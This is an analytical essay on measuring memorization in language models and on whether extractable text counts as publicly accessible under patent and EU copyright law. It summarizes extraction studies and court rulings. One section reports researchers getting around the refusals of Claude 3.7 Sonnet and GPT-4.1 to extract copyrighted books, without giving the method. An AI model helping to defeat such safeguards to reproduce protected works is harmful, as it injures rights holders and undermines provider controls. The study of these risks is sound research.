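A passage may have a high generation probability because the model memorized it or because the passage is easy to guess. When a program samples from the full vocabulary, every passage has some chance of appearing. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model counts as containing a copy only if the probability is high enough to rule out coincidence.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, from July 2026, sets out a way to decide how high a model's probability of producing a passage must be to indicate memorization. Its central idea is the matched comparison, in which researchers measure the same probability on similar text that the model can't have memorized because it was not in the training data. If the training passage scores higher, predictability alone doesn't explain the result.

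For passages that come from a large collection, such as Wikipedia, the paper turns this into a statistical procedure called a conformal test:

1. Collect control passages that were not in the training data. They should match the passages under test in source, format and length.
2. Score the controls in the same way as the passages under test, with the same model, type of prompt and sampling method.
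3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.
4. Rank the control scores and take one of them as the threshold. With N controls and a false-positive rate of α, this is the Kth-highest score, where K is α × (N + 1) rounded down. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, it is the fifth-highest.
5. Conclude that the model has memorized a passage only if its score is above the threshold.

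If a passage was not in the training data and researchers chose it in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all 5,001 scores. The chance that it beats the fifth-highest control is therefore at most 5 in 5,001, or just under 0.1%, regardless of how the scores are distributed.

The test guarantees this false-positive rate only on average over all the sets of controls that the researchers might have drawn. The true rate for the set they drew could be somewhat higher, but in this example they can be 95% confident that it is no more than 0.18%. With N controls, the test can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 1/(N + 1).

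The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so a company that tests a single leaked document can rely on it directly. It doesn't hold for a claimant who tests thousands of passages and shows a court only the few that passed, because some would pass by chance. The simplest statistical correction would require about five million controls to keep the risk of even one false positive among 5,000 passages at 0.1%.

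The estimate also depends on how closely the controls match the passages under test. If the controls are less predictable than those passages, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce too many false positives. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss memorized passages. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and removing them raised the estimated memorization rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

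### Results for short and long passages

The Wikipedia experiment used 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in OLMo 2's training data, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B a 50-token prefix from each passage and used greedy decoding.

When asked for only the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages exactly. The false-positive rate, calculated from the controls, was 1.84%, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. That 0.04% came from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

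Longer suffixes yield fewer matches but much better evidence. With top-40 sampling and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 95% to pass, because many unseen 10-token suffixes are easy to guess. A 50-token suffix needs a probability of only about nine in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers estimate that the model had memorized 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes and 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

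A test can still show that a model has memorized a phone number, even though phone numbers are short, because the digits are much harder to guess than the end of an encyclopedia sentence. The right controls would be numbers in the same format, after similar text, that were not in the training data. The model would presumably give most of them very low probabilities, so the threshold could also be low. An area code that the prompt already reveals should not count toward the match.

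### Results for whole books

The conformal test requires a random sample from a population, and a single book is not such a sample. For books, the researchers instead scored every overlapping 50-token passage, using the 50 tokens before it as the prompt. They did the same for a later book by the same author, published after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended in December 2023. They set the threshold for the earlier book at the later book's highest score, rounded up to the next power of ten.

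Before setting the threshold, they removed high-scoring passages in which the later book quoted an older work. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. A passage at the *Da Vinci Code* threshold has a one in 10²¹ chance of appearing in one attempt.

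| Book in the training data | Later book used as the control | Threshold | Share of the book above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
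| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Not reported |

These thresholds have no certified false-positive rate. Each is only the highest score in one other book, and a different control book might have given a higher one. Matching the books by author also doesn't account for how much had been written about each. Before 2024, the web was full of summaries and reviews of *The Da Vinci Code*, while *The Secret of Secrets* did not come out until 2025. That coverage may make some passages just above the threshold easier to guess. It is a less plausible explanation for passages 100,000 times above the threshold, which still make up more than half of *The Da Vinci Code*.

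### Memorized text that nobody could extract

Most of this memorized text cannot practically be extracted. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a definition of extractable memorization with two requirements:

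- The passage's score is above the threshold from a matched comparison.
- A fixed procedure produces the passage within a stated query budget, with a stated probability such as 95%.

With an illustrative budget of 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, although the model has memorized 68.5% of it. Allowing up to five token edits raises the extractable share to 18.7%.

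Even the 12.3% overstates what an ordinary reader could get. To reach that figure, a reader would need to have the 50 tokens that come just before each passage in the book, use them as the prompt, and be willing to try 100,000 times per passage to get the next few lines.

Beam search can extract memorized text with less computation than random sampling. Using about as much computation as sampling 20 outputs per passage, it recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, including 1.8% of the book that sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. Beam search needs the model's token probabilities, which anyone can get from an open-weight model but a hosted service may not provide. The definition counts any procedure that takes a comparable amount of computation, so the extractable share depends on the method and the kind of access as well as on the model.

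The definition also requires a specific passage to test. The owner of the leaked process document has one, but there is none for the scattered procedure. Researchers could still measure how reliably a model gives the procedure.

### Text the model was not trained on

Some researchers have questioned whether reproducing a text shows that it was in the training data. The main experiment is in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025). They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters (weights) on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then looked for 50-token sequences whose second half a model could reproduce exactly when given the first half, and found about 152,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

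The new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also deleted every stretch of text that shared a run of five tokens with any of those sequences, the figure fell to about 1%, but this removed almost a third of the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment, deleting only exact copies, and many of the memorized texts it found were software licenses and other boilerplate.

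Liu and colleagues also trained existing models on up to 2,000 corrupted copies of a text the models had not seen. In one version of the experiment, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly, although each copy contained only short fragments of it.

Cooper and colleagues reply that the deleted sequences had near-duplicates elsewhere in the training data. In their view, a model trained on a near-duplicate has effectively been trained on the text, so completing it is evidence of memorization rather than a counterexample. They add that a result from one procedure without a matched comparison is not evidence for or against claims that use such a comparison.

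The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Liu and colleagues themselves found near-duplicates for every leftover sequence they looked up. They report a high overlap between the texts a model completes and the texts in its training data, and no case of what they call creative generalization. They were criticizing the common practice of deciding whether a text was in the training data by looking for shared runs of tokens. The sequences that survived their strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Unseen patterns of the same kind should score just as high, so a matched comparison would not count the surviving sequences as memorization.

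The remaining dispute matters more for some legal claims than for others. If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage, it almost certainly trained on that passage in some form, but not necessarily on a particular copy. A publisher trying to prove that a developer copied its website would therefore need to rule out quotations and reposts elsewhere. The source matters little for public accessibility, because people can get the text from the model either way. The experiment also suggests that removing one page from the training data may not stop a new model from producing the deleted phone number if similar pages remain.

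### Failed extractions

A model may have memorized a text that researchers fail to extract. Cooper and colleagues state that a passage scoring below the threshold supports no conclusion either way. The conformal test limits false positives but does not estimate how much memorized text it misses. Llama 3.1 may therefore have memorized parts of *Killer Instinct*, even though the researchers found almost no sign that it had.

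Greedy decoding and exact matching also missed a good deal of memorization that newer measures found. A developer who reports extracting nothing in its tests has shown only that the prompts it tried failed with the method it used. How much this should count in court depends partly on who bears the burden of proof.

A failed attempt to extract a passage from a model is better evidence that the public can't access the passage than that the model hasn't memorized it. If skilled researchers can't extract it with a realistic budget, most people probably can't either. That may change for an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded it can try again whenever somebody finds a better method.

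## How much effort extraction takes, and whether that is reasonable diligence

Under patent law, a searcher should try several keyword searches but need not skim hundreds of irrelevant titles. Extraction experiments also measure effort, in attempts, dollars and the amount of text in the prompt. Attempts to recover whole books are the experiments most like a real search.

### Fifty books on open-weight models

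Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 17 models on 50 books from the Books3 collection. The books were not chosen at random and include popular novels, some academic texts and works by authors who were suing Meta. The researchers took a 50-token prefix about every ten characters in each book and calculated the chance that the model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that chance was at least 0.1% per attempt.

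Most models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest extraction rate on random passages from Books3, at just over 0.6%. But it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much the results for two books varied across three models whose training data included Books3. Each figure is the share of the book in passages that the model produces with at least the stated probability.

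| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
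| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

For 43% of *Harry Potter*, somebody with the right 50 tokens would need no more than two attempts on average with Llama 3.1 70B. The same person would get almost nothing from Pythia. One can therefore infer very little about how hard a document is to extract from the fact that it was in the training data.

The results also varied within books. The seven largest models had all memorized the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which were famous quotations with many copies online. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but some long stretches could not be extracted even when the prompt contained the preceding 800 tokens.

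In the extreme case, *Harry Potter*, the researchers started Llama 3.1 70B with seven tokens, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it write 50 tokens at a time using beam search, adding each new piece of output to the next prompt. Apart from this, the program only inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter. The result had a word-level similarity of 0.992 to the real book, where 1 means identical. The researchers say this method would not extract most of the other books they tested.

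### Four commercial systems

People who use a hosted chatbot can't run beam search, and they face the provider's safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each system a short piece of a book's opening, usually from the first sentence or two, and told it to continue the text exactly. If the reply was close enough, they kept asking it to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

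Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 followed the researchers' instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards, which took about 20 times as many attempts for GPT-4.1 as for Claude. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The share recovered includes only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

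| System | Safeguards bypassed at the start | Share of book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each system and mostly reported their most successful run, so the table does not rank the systems. The costs exclude the attempts needed to find those settings. GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its safeguards, since it refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers restarted from the first sentence of each chapter, they recovered more text.

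Other books were much harder to extract. Most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of the text, though Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of which are out of copyright. Extracting 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok cost $42.36, and none of the four systems produced anything beyond the opening of Courtney Milan's romance novel *The Duchess War*.

### A disputed result from fine-tuned models

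Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned three models, giving them further training on the narrow task of turning plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data. According to the paper, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books, although the prompts contained only plot descriptions.

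Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this headline figure is invalid. Cooper co-authored both book studies above and published the critique after people planning copyright suits asked about citing the result.

Much of the dispute is about how the paper counts words. For each passage of 300 to 500 words, Liu and colleagues generated 100 outputs. They marked a word in the book as covered if it fell within any run of five or more words that also appeared in one of the outputs. Researchers normally require a match of about 37 words as evidence of memorization, because a match on a short phrase such as "two cups on the table" may be a coincidence. Cooper found that reported coverage was 20% to 51% in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, even though no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words.

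The prompts may also have revealed part of the answer. Each summary was about half as long as its passage and kept the events in the same order. A capable model could match a short run of words by rearranging names and phrases from the summary. Liu and colleagues removed any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't catch runs the model assembled from different parts of the prompt. Cooper says they should have run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained.

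Liu and colleagues answer some of this in a revised version of the paper. In the experiments where the fine-tuning books and the test books had different authors, average coverage was 48.54%. When they compared outputs about one book with the text of an unrelated book, the average was 11.10%, so coincidence can't explain most of the coverage. But those outputs came from summaries of the first book, not the unrelated one, so the comparison can't show how much the summaries leaked.

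The revised paper also breaks the matches down by length, and the breakdown supports Cooper's main complaint. Runs of five to nine words account for 76.6% of the covered text in those experiments. Runs of 50 words or more account for 5.6%, or less than 3% of an average book. A few books are exceptions, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where runs of that length cover 68.9% of the book for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Cooper accepts that the longest matches are genuine and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of undiscovered memorization.

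The most important objection for public accessibility is that this extraction is impractical. Liu and colleagues wrote the summaries from the book, and anyone who wanted to pick out the matching fragments and put them in order would need the book again. Cooper also estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 for each of the 81 books, and asks why anyone would pay that for scattered fragments of a book that sells for much less.

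### Matching the legal elements to measurements

Each of the six elements of accessibility in patent law has a rough counterpart that researchers can measure or look up.

| Legal element | What to measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get access | Whether the model is open-weight or hosted | People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times in May 2025 |
| How they find it | The chance of getting the text from prompts a seeker could think of | Both book studies started from the book's own words |
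| Effort needed | The query budget and its price | $1.37 to $119.97 for one run on *Harry Potter* |
| Restrictions on use | Filters, refusals, rate limits and terms of use | Two of four systems refused at first |
| Duration | How long the same version of the model is on offer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet had left Anthropic's app about nine months after release |
| Form | Whether the output is exact, near-exact or only similar | A similarity of 0.992 for *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B |

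Three of these are fairly easy to establish. Anyone can check whether a model is open-weight. Nine months is far longer than the three days that were enough for a poster display in *Klopfenstein*, though a challenger would still have to show which version of a hosted model was running on the relevant date. Once someone has the original text, a program can compare it with the output.

Restrictions are harder to assess because a provider can change them without changing the model. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could enforce a query budget by limiting how often people can use the model. With a limit of 100 attempts a day, 3,000 attempts would take a month. Some filters detect particular works. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes returned an empty response that named the book its output had matched.

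It is also unclear whether a diligent searcher would try to get around a refusal. The patent decisions offer little help because they concern catalogs, websites and conference posters, where the searcher did nothing the owner was trying to prevent. It seems reasonable to give more weight to what a system provides in response to a plain request. On that view, the 76.8% from Gemini is better evidence of public access than the 95.8% from Claude.

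The largest gap in the evidence concerns how people would find the text. Researchers usually report the chance of getting a passage from one particular prompt. A seeker may use many different prompts, so the chance that matters is an average over all of them:

Chance per attempt = sum over all prompts of (chance that the seeker uses the prompt × chance that the prompt produces the text)

Suppose one in every 1,000 prompts that people try produces the passage 90% of the time, and the rest never produce it. The overall chance is then 0.09% per attempt, but a researcher who tested only the good prompt would report 90%. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), which examines extraction through hosted services, similarly finds that extraction takes less effort when the person attempting it knows more in advance.

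### What $3 buys

Price turns out to be a minor obstacle for a short text. Take a passage that a model produces in 0.1% of attempts, the lowest chance that counted as extraction in the study of 50 books. The formula from Hayes and colleagues gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one exact copy:

n = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

If each attempt uses 100 tokens and a million tokens cost $10 (round numbers for illustration), an attempt costs a tenth of a cent and the whole search costs about $3. The next table applies the same prices to other probabilities.

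| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of success | Cost | Correct outputs to expect | Wrong outputs to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Half a cent | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 10% | 29 | 3 cents | 3 | 26 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 cents | 3 | 296 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $3 | 3 | 2,992 |
| 0.003% | About 100,000 | $100 | 3 | About 100,000 |

The last row corresponds to the query budget that Cooper and colleagues use as an illustration in their definition of extractable memorization. That budget would cost $100, which is less than most trips to the Freiburg library whose single copy of a thesis counted as publicly accessible in *Hall*. If reasonable diligence were only a matter of money, a great deal of memorized text would meet the standard.

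Long texts cost more to recover this way because each search recovers only 50 tokens. A book of 100,000 tokens contains 2,000 passages of that length. Recovering every second passage at $3 each would cost $3,000, and the seeker would need the other half of the book to use as prompts. Gemini, however, produced most of *Harry Potter* for $2.44 because it had memorized the book well enough to continue from its own output.

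A low chance per attempt can still produce many copies if enough people use the model. The study of 50 books gives the example of a million users who each happen to enter the words before a passage. If the model has a 0.1% chance of producing the passage each time, about 1,000 of them would receive it. That could matter to a copyright owner counting copies, but it doesn't help a particular person looking for the passage, and the test in patent law is what such a person could find.

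### Recognizing the correct output

Identifying the correct outputs is a more serious problem than cost, as the table's last two columns show. As the chance per attempt falls, the number of correct outputs stays at about three while the number of wrong ones keeps growing. For the passage with a 0.1% chance, spending $3 produces about 3,000 outputs, and nothing marks the three that are right. Cooper and colleagues point out this problem with their own method. Hayes and colleagues describe the outputs as an "anonymity set" that can conceal the true text.

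The researcher in *Acceleration Bay* would have had to skim hundreds of titles in the library, but would have known the right report on reaching it. Someone extracting text from a model may not recognize the right output, because wrong outputs can look just like it. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote new scenes with the book's characters and much of its plot, but the output contained no near-exact passage of 100 words. A reader who had never seen the novel could easily have taken it for the real text.

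A seeker without the original can narrow down the outputs, for example by looking for repetition. If the same text appears in 60 out of 100 attempts, it is probably not a random invention, although a model can repeat a mistake. This stops working when the model rarely produces the original. An output that appears three times in 3,000 attempts hardly stands out, and a wrong version may appear more often.

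Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also see the probability the model assigned to each token. A long, unusual passage in which nearly every token has a high probability is likely to be memorized. Carlini and colleagues used similar clues to pick out candidates from GPT-2's output, but then checked them against the web and the training data. Even if a passage is memorized, it may not come from the document the seeker wants.

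The most reliable method is to check the output against something outside the model, and how hard that is depends on the information. Someone with a list of 3,000 possible phone numbers can call them, but that would be a lot of work. Someone who extracts a passage from a novel can check it against a library copy, but then no longer needs the model. The published papers would confirm the individual steps of the scattered procedure, but perhaps not that the steps work together.

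The leaked process document is the hardest to check. A competitor with 3,000 versions that differ in their temperatures and quantities could find the right one only by testing them. Even reading them at one a minute would take 50 hours. In patent law, the need for testing would probably defeat the claim that the model had disclosed the process, because a disclosure must let the reader make the invention without further research or experimentation. But if the model gave the right version in nine out of ten attempts, the competitor would have good reason to try that version first.

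### What researchers know and searchers do not

In most extraction experiments, the researcher already has the target text, takes the prompt from it, and checks the outputs against it. The researcher can also use it to choose the settings. Ahmed and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings for Gemini on *Harry Potter*, and the amount of text recovered varied considerably between them. They kept the combination that recovered the most, which they could identify only by comparing the outputs with the book.

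Prompting a model with a 50-token prefix from a document is a sensible way to find out what the model has memorized, since a better prompt reveals more. But it skips most of the work in a legal search. Patent law's diligent searcher has not read the document, and the prefix reveals far more about it than the students' names, which were not enough to make the theses publicly accessible in *Cronyn*.

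An experiment could come closer to the legal question by keeping the document away from the people doing the search:

1. Recruit people with ordinary skill in the field who have not seen the document, and tell them only what problem they are trying to solve.
2. Let them write their own prompts, within a fixed budget of attempts, money and time.
3. Ask them to choose the output that they would rely on.
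4. Compare their choices with the document.
5. Repeat the search with a similar document that the model never saw, to find out how often people would have reached the answer without memorization.

The share of people who chose the right output would measure the combined effect of the prompt, the effort and the recognition problem, though a court would still have to decide what share is enough. Neither of the book studies attempted this, because both were designed to answer a different question. Without such an experiment, a high extraction rate from a prefix shows that the text is in the model and that somebody who already has part of it could get more, but not that a diligent searcher would have found it.

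### Famous works

One reply is that finding a famous work takes no inside knowledge. A person who knows the title *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* can look up its first sentence in seconds, and Gemini and Grok produced most of the book when given little more than that. Checking the result is also easy, so finding and recognizing the text are not much of a problem for books like this one.

The reply works for fewer books than one might expect. *A Game of Thrones* is as well known as almost any recent novel, yet Grok reproduced only 1.3% of it. Knowing a book's story may not be enough either. Before fine-tuning GPT-4o, Liu and colleagues gave it the author's name and detailed plot summaries for 81 books, and it never reproduced a passage longer than 26 words. But they had asked it to imitate the author's style. If they had asked for the text directly, it might have reproduced more, or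 it might have refused.

The question also tends to matter less for famous books. A book that many people discuss and quote has more copies online, and models memorize text that appears many times in their training data. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.704) between a book's number of ratings on the review site Goodreads and their measure of memorization, though that measure includes the disputed short matches. The texts that are easiest to get from a model are therefore often the easiest to get elsewhere, and a patent challenger would cite the book itself. Copyright is different because an owner can object to a new source of copies even when the work is widely sold. In the German case *GEMA v. OpenAI*, it mattered that simple prompts were enough to extract the text.

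The leaked process document normally has none of these advantages. It has no well-known title or opening line, and a model probably wouldn't memorize it from a single forum post. A leak that spread widely before the company had it taken down would be an exception. Many copies could then have entered the training data, and people in the industry might know the document by name and remember how it began. If the company later managed to remove every copy from the web, extracting the document from a model could be practical and also the only way left to get it.

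## Copyright rulings on whether offering a model makes its contents available

In the European Union, authors have an exclusive right to communicate their works to the public. Offering people access to a work can be enough to infringe this right, and the copyright owner doesn't have to show that a diligent searcher would have found the work in a model. Two judgments from Munich apply the right to generative models, and they come closer than any patent case to deciding whether a developer makes memorized works available by offering a model.

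### Links, copies and the "new public"

Communication to the public requires an act that gives access to a work and a public that receives that access. If the work is already online with the owner's consent, a second communication by the same technical means infringes only if it reaches a "new public", meaning people the owner did not have in mind when authorizing the first.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this idea to links in *Svensson* (2014). Swedish journalists had written articles that the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published on its website. Another company, Retriever Sverige, gave its customers links to the articles. The court held that a link gives the public access whether or not anybody clicks on it. The journalists still lost, because the newspaper's website was already open to all internet users and the links therefore did not reach a new public. A link that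 got readers around a paywall would have reached one.

*Renckhoff* (2018) concerned a copy rather than a link. The photographer Dirk Renckhoff had licensed a picture of Córdoba to a travel website, where anyone could see it. A pupil at a German school downloaded it for a presentation, crediting the travel website, and the school put the presentation on its own site. The court's Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a ruling to the judges, thought this was lawful, but the court disagreed. It held that Renckhoff had consented only to showing the picture to the travel website's visitors, so visitors to the school's site were a new public.

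Every visitor to the school's website could have opened the travel page instead, but the court treated the copy differently from a link to protect the owner's control of the work. If an owner takes a page down, links to it stop working, while a copy on another server stays online. If the court had treated the copy like a link, owners would have lost control of a work as soon as they let people see it for free.

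On this reasoning, a memorized work is more like the school's copy than Retriever's links, because it stays in the weights after the original page is gone. Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright* makes a similar argument about chatbots that retrieve articles from the web. A chatbot delivers the text itself, and authors may not have considered that use when they published, so its users could be a new audience.

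### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". ChatGPT had returned the lyrics with few changes in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models contain learned patterns, not the songs, and that users are responsible for what they get the chatbot to write.

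The Munich court ruled mostly for GEMA on November 11, 2025. The parties agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. According to Chambers and Partners' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, the judges found the matching text too long and complex to be a coincidence. They held that the weights contained a reproduction of the lyrics, even though people need a machine to perceive it. They also held that the EU exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of works) does not cover keeping a work inside a model.

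The judges treated the outputs as a separate infringement. They found that the chatbot copied the lyrics and made them available to the public when it gave them to users. They held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and operated the models, while the users had only asked simple questions.

### Suno and the offer of a model

The Munich Regional Court I (2026) went further in *GEMA v Suno*, decided on July 31, 2026. Suno's service generates songs from written prompts. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5", but not their lyrics or recordings. Suno accepted that it had trained on the songs and copied them from YouTube by getting around the site's technical protection.

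GEMA's prompts gave the title, the lyrics and the musical style. Suno objected that the prompts were complex and that GEMA had refined them to produce infringing music. The court considered them simple and open-ended. Although the prompts included whole lyrics, GEMA was suing over the melodies, which had to come from the model.

The lyrics probably did help, though. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), Suno's training data linked each audio file to its title, genre and lyrics, so a user who enters the lyrics is supplying something like a prefix. Anybody can look up the words of "Daddy Cool", unlike the prefixes used in most extraction experiments.

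GEMA ran identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the outputs that most resembled the songs. Suno argued that this made GEMA responsible for the results. Reed Smith (2026) reports that the court disagreed, even where GEMA had repeated a prompt more than 100 times. The court reasoned that Suno had chosen the training data and designed the models, and that the models, not the prompts, determined the substance of the music.

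This answer is convincing about responsibility, but the number of attempts still matters for how accessible the songs were. If only one of 176 outputs had matched, the estimated chance per attempt would be about 0.6%, and a user would need roughly 530 attempts for a 95% chance of a match. If nearly all had matched, one or two attempts would be enough. Selecting the closest outputs also makes chance resemblances more likely, particularly in pop music, where many songs share chords and rhythms. Repeating the test with similar songs that Suno had not trained on would show how often that happens.

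According to Conventus Law, the Munich Regional Court I prohibited four acts: copying the works for training in the United States, reproducing them in the model, communicating them to the public by offering the model, and copying and communicating them through the outputs. Offering the model is therefore an infringement in itself. In an English translation, the order prohibits "public performance through Suno's offering", which covers offering either the model or a music application that uses it. "Public performance" is probably a translation of the German term for communication to the public. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes this part of the order as a ban in Germany on offering the model trained on these works.

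According to Simmons & Simmons, the judges reasoned that Suno had made recognizable versions of the songs available for retrieval by a potentially large number of people, including a new audience. They held that the "mere possibility of access" was enough.

In *Svensson*, too, it did not matter whether anyone used the access. But a link reliably opens the article for anyone who clicks, while a model may not produce a song when asked for it. The Munich court found that simple prompts produced recognizable versions of the songs, so it did not need to decide how unlikely an output could be and still count as making the work available. The judgment is hard to read as covering every memorized work, including passages that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract by random sampling.

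The case also did not involve an open-weight release, since Suno kept its models on servers and sold access to them. For open-weight models, the argument about availability seems stronger because people who download a model receive the memorized copy itself, but the argument about responsibility is weaker because someone else runs the model and chooses how to use it.

The two German judgments were not final when the law firms wrote about them in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's appeal was before the Munich Court of Appeals, and Suno could still appeal. No higher court had yet reviewed the reasoning about memorization that both judgments rely on.

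### Why Getty lost in England

A week before the *GEMA v OpenAI* judgment, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. During the trial, Getty dropped its copyright claims about the model's outputs and about its training, which Getty could not show had happened in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there.

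Under British law, an article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because making the model had involved copying photographs, even if the finished weights did not contain any. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights could in principle qualify. But an infringing copy must still be a copy, and she found that the model had never stored or reproduced Getty's works.

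The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges in *Suno* compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original, and calls this a direct contradiction of *Getty*. The courts described models differently, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in the evidence. GEMA showed that the models reproduced particular songs, while Getty's claim did not depend on memorization and the judge did not find any.

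The finding about Getty's photographs also doesn't show whether Stable Diffusion memorized anything else. Researchers had extracted the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from an early version. A claimant who proved similar memorization of its own pictures might win in England without the court having to reject Justice Smith's reasoning. Because Getty dropped its claim about outputs, the judgment does not decide whether offering a model communicates memorized works to the public. The Court of Appeal listed Getty's appeal for November 10, 2026.

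### The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company v Google*

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court concerns a chatbot that retrieves web pages. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over Gemini's answers about its news articles. One article reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarize it, the answer described a special pool, its dimensions, and the public's reaction to the plan, none of which were in the article.

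Like Company does not claim copyright in the articles but relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on November 3, divides the analysis into a "relevant part" about chatbot answers and a "hypothetical part" about training.

Advocate General Szpunar proposes that two factors determine whether a chatbot's answer falls under the publisher's right of reproduction, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion. The first is whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. The second is whether the answer merely reports the facts or reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original.

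Making an article available to the public is a separate issue. In Szpunar's view, a chatbot generally does this when the article's expression is *systematically* recognizable, to that same extent, in the chatbot's answers to questions about it. He considers the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

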